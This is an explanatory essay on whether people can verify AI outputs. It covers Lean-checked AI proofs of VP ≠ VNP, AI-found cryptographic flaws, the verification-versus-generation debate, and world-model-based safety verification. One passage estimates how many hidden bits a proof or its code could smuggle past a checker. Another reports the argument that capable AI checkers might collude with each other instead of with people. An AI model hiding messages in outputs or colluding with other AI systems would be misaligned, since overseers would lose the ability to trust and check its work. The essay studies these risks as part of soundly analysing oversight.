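AI-written proofs from November 2026 show how much proofs of a single theorem can vary. The theorem, VP ≠ VNP, concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Larger tables have more products to add up, and again only the determinant gives some of them a minus sign. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that a computer can calculate the determinant of an n-by-n table in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979 that no circuit of additions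 and multiplications can do this for the permanent.

Anthropic released a proof on 23 November, and OpenAI released another a few hours later. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026) writes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the two proofs establish different bounds. Leaving out constant factors, Anthropic's proof shows that a circuit for the permanent needs at least 2^((log n)^(4/3)) operations, and OpenAI's has 5/4 in place of 4/3. Both bounds eventually exceed every fixed power n^c, which equals 2^(c log n). Anthropic's does so once log n is greater than c³, and OpenAI's once log n is greater than c⁴.

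Alice's oracle would have output 1 for either proof. *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026) reports that the two arguments readers received share some ideas but differ at key steps. It also quotes Tom Gur of the University of Cambridge, who considers the work far beyond mathematicians' previous techniques and a source of powerful tools for studying how hard problems are. Readers could not have learned those tools from the oracle's output, because it would not have included the arguments.

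*Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic's paper has 70 pages and the accompanying code has about 73,000 lines. If one line in ten could take either of two equally valid forms, the code could carry 7,300 bits besides the fact that the theorem is true. Beyond about 30 bits, the bound from counting bits no longer protects against a one-in-a-billion event. The paper could carry even more, because the proof checker reads only the code. At 3,000 characters a page, 70 pages of basic English text can carry about 1.4 million bits. These figures are capacities and don't suggest that either proof contains anything except mathematics. But a designer who promises that readers can learn only whether a theorem is true has to withhold the proof from them.

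### What a proof checker certifies

Both proofs come with code in Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. A small program called the kernel checks every step. Aaronson says this certifies the proofs well beyond what journals normally require. Ordinary papers are more prone to error. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, about 45% of them with some Lean code. It adds that authors have since retracted three of the papers without Lean code because of a sign error.

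Checking a proof in Lean still relies on some assumptions. The kernel has to be correct, and Xena notes that Lean's once had a bug of the kind that can let a false proof through. The proof also has to be complete and rest on accepted axioms. The Riemann hypothesis, Alice's example, received an AI-written Lean proof in November 2026. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that all 175,187 modules compiled, that the main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, and that two independently written kernels also accepted the proof. For an undetected bug to have let a false proof through, it would have to exist in several programs written by different people.

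If somebody writes the wrong condition into a definition, the kernel may correctly approve a proof of the wrong theorem. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of research papers translated into Lean by AI, says that people still have to check whether each formal statement matches the original. Fixing the statement in advance avoids most of this work. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes a Lean proof written by AI agents. A separate program confirmed that they had proved the version of the theorem already in Mathlib, the Lean community's shared library. Alice's oracle has the same safeguard, since people choose its theorems beforehand.

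A correct theorem can mislead somebody who applies it outside its model. VP ≠ VNP is about circuits that only add and multiply. A real computer can also inspect and rearrange the individual digits of a number, and Computational Complexity warns that algebraic circuits could be much weaker than ordinary ones. If a company protected its files with a code that was safe as long as nobody could calculate permanents quickly, the theorem would not guarantee that the files were safe, because it rules out fast methods only for algebraic circuits and an attacker could use an ordinary computer.

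The theorem has had some effects that nobody could have predicted from its statement. Aaronson raised his confidence that P ≠ NP, a more famous conjecture, from 95% to 96%. Other mathematicians had spent years on Geometric Complexity Theory, a programme to separate the permanent from the determinant using algebraic geometry. Anthropic's proof uses almost no algebraic geometry, and Computational Complexity says it is unclear what this means for the programme. Universities may also hire different people because of the result, and the kernel does not check for effects like that.

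### A correct result that changes the world's plans

Some mathematical results matter to anyone who uses a bank. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each company's researchers, while testing its unreleased models, had independently discovered flaws in cryptography used across the internet. The flaws are in the mathematics itself, so they existed long before anyone noticed them. The companies say the flaws are not an immediate threat to the public and don't affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are newer encryption methods designed to withstand quantum computers.

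The companies have restricted access to the findings and have not published their methods, so the public has learned little more than that the weaknesses exist, as if an oracle had proved a theorem and then destroyed the proof. In response to the findings, the US government has called for a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, and both companies have brought forward their own moves from several years away to the first half of 2027. The government and the companies know much more than the public, so their response is not a clean test of what one bit can do, but a bank that has read only the announcement also has a new reason to move sooner.

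Checking the mathematics would not have prevented any of this. It would have caught a mistake in the findings, and everyone could then have kept their old plans. But the findings are correct, so checking them makes people more willing to act on them. Publishing a verified attack could also help criminals, who would know from the proof that it worked.

Unverified claims can spread too. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes intense speculation over the Thanksgiving weekend that Anthropic had found a fast way to factor large numbers, which would have broken encryption across the internet. The algorithm the company then announced was much less alarming. It attacked a scheme that is not in wide use, and would need a quantum computer with more quantum bits than there are atoms in the known universe. A checked result would have stopped the rumour earlier, so checking can reduce an output's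 effects when people believe something false about it.

Some attacks are very easy to check. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described a serious weakness in HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and a new attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither affected any system in production. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that anyone can verify the HAWK attack by running the code on a weaker version of the scheme and seeing whether it recovers the keys. The AES result is harder to confirm because it only makes an attack faster. Anyone who confirms the HAWK attack this way also has a working attack on the weaker version.

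These findings weaken Bob's objection that an oracle limited to theorems would be useless, so they also give us less reason to think it would be harmless. A proof that a cipher can be broken quickly could be worth billions of dollars, even to people who learned nothing else. It could also set off a costly and disorderly rush to replace the cipher.

To forbid questions about cryptography, designers would have to recognise them. Mathematicians studied prime factors for more than two thousand years before anyone used them to protect messages. Today, as Quanta Magazine explains, online encryption depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. A designer vetting theorems in 1900 would have had no reason to reject one about factoring.

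### Plans that people could not have made

People who hope that advanced AI will cure diseases or make other AI systems safe want plans and designs from it more than theorems. In the list that MIRI published, Yudkowsky argues that people could not check a plan powerful enough to save the world. In his view, they would need the AI only if they couldn't already carry out such a plan themselves. The plan would then depend on something about the world that the AI has worked out and they haven't, so they couldn't trace all its results from what they know. He concludes that an AI whose plans people can fully follow in advance is much weaker than they are in that field.

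Paul Christiano, who helped develop methods for training AI from human feedback, disagreed in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). In his experience, work in almost every field of research and development is much easier to check than to produce. An engineer can often recognise a good idea that she would have needed years to find. If he is right, people could use AI to do research on AI safety and keep only the parts that pass their checks.

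John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, doubts that checking a solution is generally easier than producing one. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022), he traces the opposite intuition to the question of whether P equals NP. P contains the problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP contains those whose solutions it can check quickly. Factoring a large number seems to be hard, for example, but anyone can check the factors by multiplying them. Wentworth points out that a problem belongs to NP only if its solutions are easy to check, so NP can't show that checking is easy for problems outside it. His counterexample is the halting problem. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no method can always tell whether someone else's program will.

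Wentworth's example refutes the general claim, but Christiano could reasonably reply that the person who wrote a program usually knows why it stops and could attach a proof, and that a buyer could refuse every program without one. People don't need to be able to check everything an AI might produce, as long as it produces something good in a form they can check and they are willing to reject the rest.

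The mathematics of 2026 meets that condition. People failed to prove Valiant's conjecture for 47 years, but Lean could still check a proof of it. Nobody has to understand a proof for Lean to check it. Aaronson (2026) describes in *The Mathocalypse* OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find approximate solutions to certain problems. The proof came with a Lean certificate, but Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for much of her career, thought the accompanying paper was so badly written that nobody could read it without help from AI.

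People can check some outputs that they could not have produced, which is a serious problem for the broadest version of Yudkowsky's argument. It is less of a problem for his claim about plans. Someone can verify a proof by checking that its steps are valid, but whether a plan is good depends on its consequences, and nobody can prove that a new material, for example, will cause no harm anywhere.

People can also test a plan by trying it on a small scale. Yudkowsky's thirteenth-century observers could not have explained the air conditioner, but they could have felt its cold air. Such a test works best for effects that people are looking for. Around 1930, chemists introduced chlorofluorocarbons as refrigerator coolants because the gases were neither flammable nor toxic. In 1974, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that the same gases could destroy the ozone layer. The original tests were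 correct about flammability and toxicity, but they did not cover effects on the upper atmosphere.

### How accurate a reviewer has to be

If good proposals are rare, most of the ones a reviewer approves can be bad even when her error rate is small. Suppose one AI safety proposal in 1,000 would work, and a reviewer approves every good proposal but also 1% of the bad ones. Out of 1,000 proposals, she approves the good one and about ten bad ones, so only about 9% of those she approves would work. Adding a second reviewer with the same error rate would raise the figure to about 91% if the two made their mistakes independently. People's mistakes often aren't independent. At West Midlands Police, several people in turn let through a reference to a football match that had never happened. A proof checker avoids the problem because it almost never accepts a bad proof, however rare good ones are.

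Reviewers of research are much less accurate than proof checkers. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models could pick the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. Sixty percent is about 55 pairs, which is at the top of the range that random guessing would produce about 95% of the time (37 to 55). When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November 2026 with three newer models, two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

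Even a perfect score would show only that the model shares the experts' taste, and they may be wrong about which proposals would work. AI safety researchers who disagree about a proposal may have to try it out, whereas mathematicians can check a disputed proof step by step. Christiano's claim is therefore probably weaker for AI safety than for mathematics, and a model's success at proving theorems is not much evidence that it can judge which research is worth doing.

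A highly capable AI might not be a trustworthy checker of another one's plans. Yudkowsky argues that such systems might cooperate with each other instead of with people.

### Verifying an output against a model of the world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending proofs from mathematics to an AI's effects on the world. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI affects the outside world, a *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* supplies a proof that the AI meets the specification in the model. In the simple case of the dam, the equation is the world model, the rule that the volume never goes above 100 is the specification, and the arithmetic is the proof. The AI that wrote the schedule can be completely opaque, because the check doesn't depend on its reasoning.

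The proof covers only the paths that the model includes. A designer who had proved, within the model, that a share-scoring tool adds at most $500 of spending through the client would still have been wrong by $60,000 about the tool's effect on the market.

Defenders of the approach reply that a model can be conservative, allowing for every outcome that could happen without predicting which one will. Let W(a) be the set of outcomes that could actually follow output a, M(a) the set that the model allows, and S the set of acceptable outcomes. The verifier proves that M(a) lies inside S. If W(a) also lies inside M(a), then W(a) lies inside S, and the output is safe in the actual world.

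This is a good answer to part of the objection. The dam's model allows any inflow up to 30, whether the water comes from a storm, melting snow or a burst dam upstream, so it covers causes that nobody listed. The broker's cap on orders worked the same way, since the broker didn't need to know why people were buying. But allowing for a wide range of inflows doesn't protect the people at the campsite. The model has no variable for them and the specification doesn't mention them, so the verifier would approve a release that drowned them. A conservative model can therefore cover unknown causes, but only of the effects it tracks.

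No verifier can prove that W(a) lies inside M(a), either. Engineers have to support that claim with measurements, and the more cautious they are, the fewer outputs pass. If they allow for inflows of 40 a day, the dam has to release 30 a day to be sure it won't overflow, but the gates can release only 25, so no schedule passes. The same happens with inflows of 30 if someone adds the campsite to the model and limits releases to 15, because preventing an overflow takes 20. Such a result can be useful, because the operators learn that they need to move the campers before the rain arrives. In other cases, people would have a checker that rejects everything, and they would be strongly tempted to relax the model until something passes.

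The approach's defenders also suggest limiting it to narrow domains, where engineers know most of the variables and can test the model against measurements. A reservoir or an electricity grid is a plausible candidate, but housing policy is not, because the effects of an AI's advice to a government depend on what millions of people believe and decide. A narrow domain makes the model easier to get right, but outputs can still have effects outside it, as when water released from a dam flows past the last gauge.

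By late 2026, AI had made the proofs much easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Until recently, such work took experts so long that it was impractical for most software projects. The method suits compiled code well because engineers design processors to follow written rules, which a proof can use as its model. Nobody has written comparable rules for how a grants official or the readers of a newsletter will behave.

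Proofs that are easy to produce do help with the modelling in one way. When somebody discovers a missing path, engineers can add it and recheck every output with little effort, where they might once have kept using the old proof for years. At the dam, they could redo the calculation within minutes of learning about the campsite, but somebody would first have to tell them it was there.
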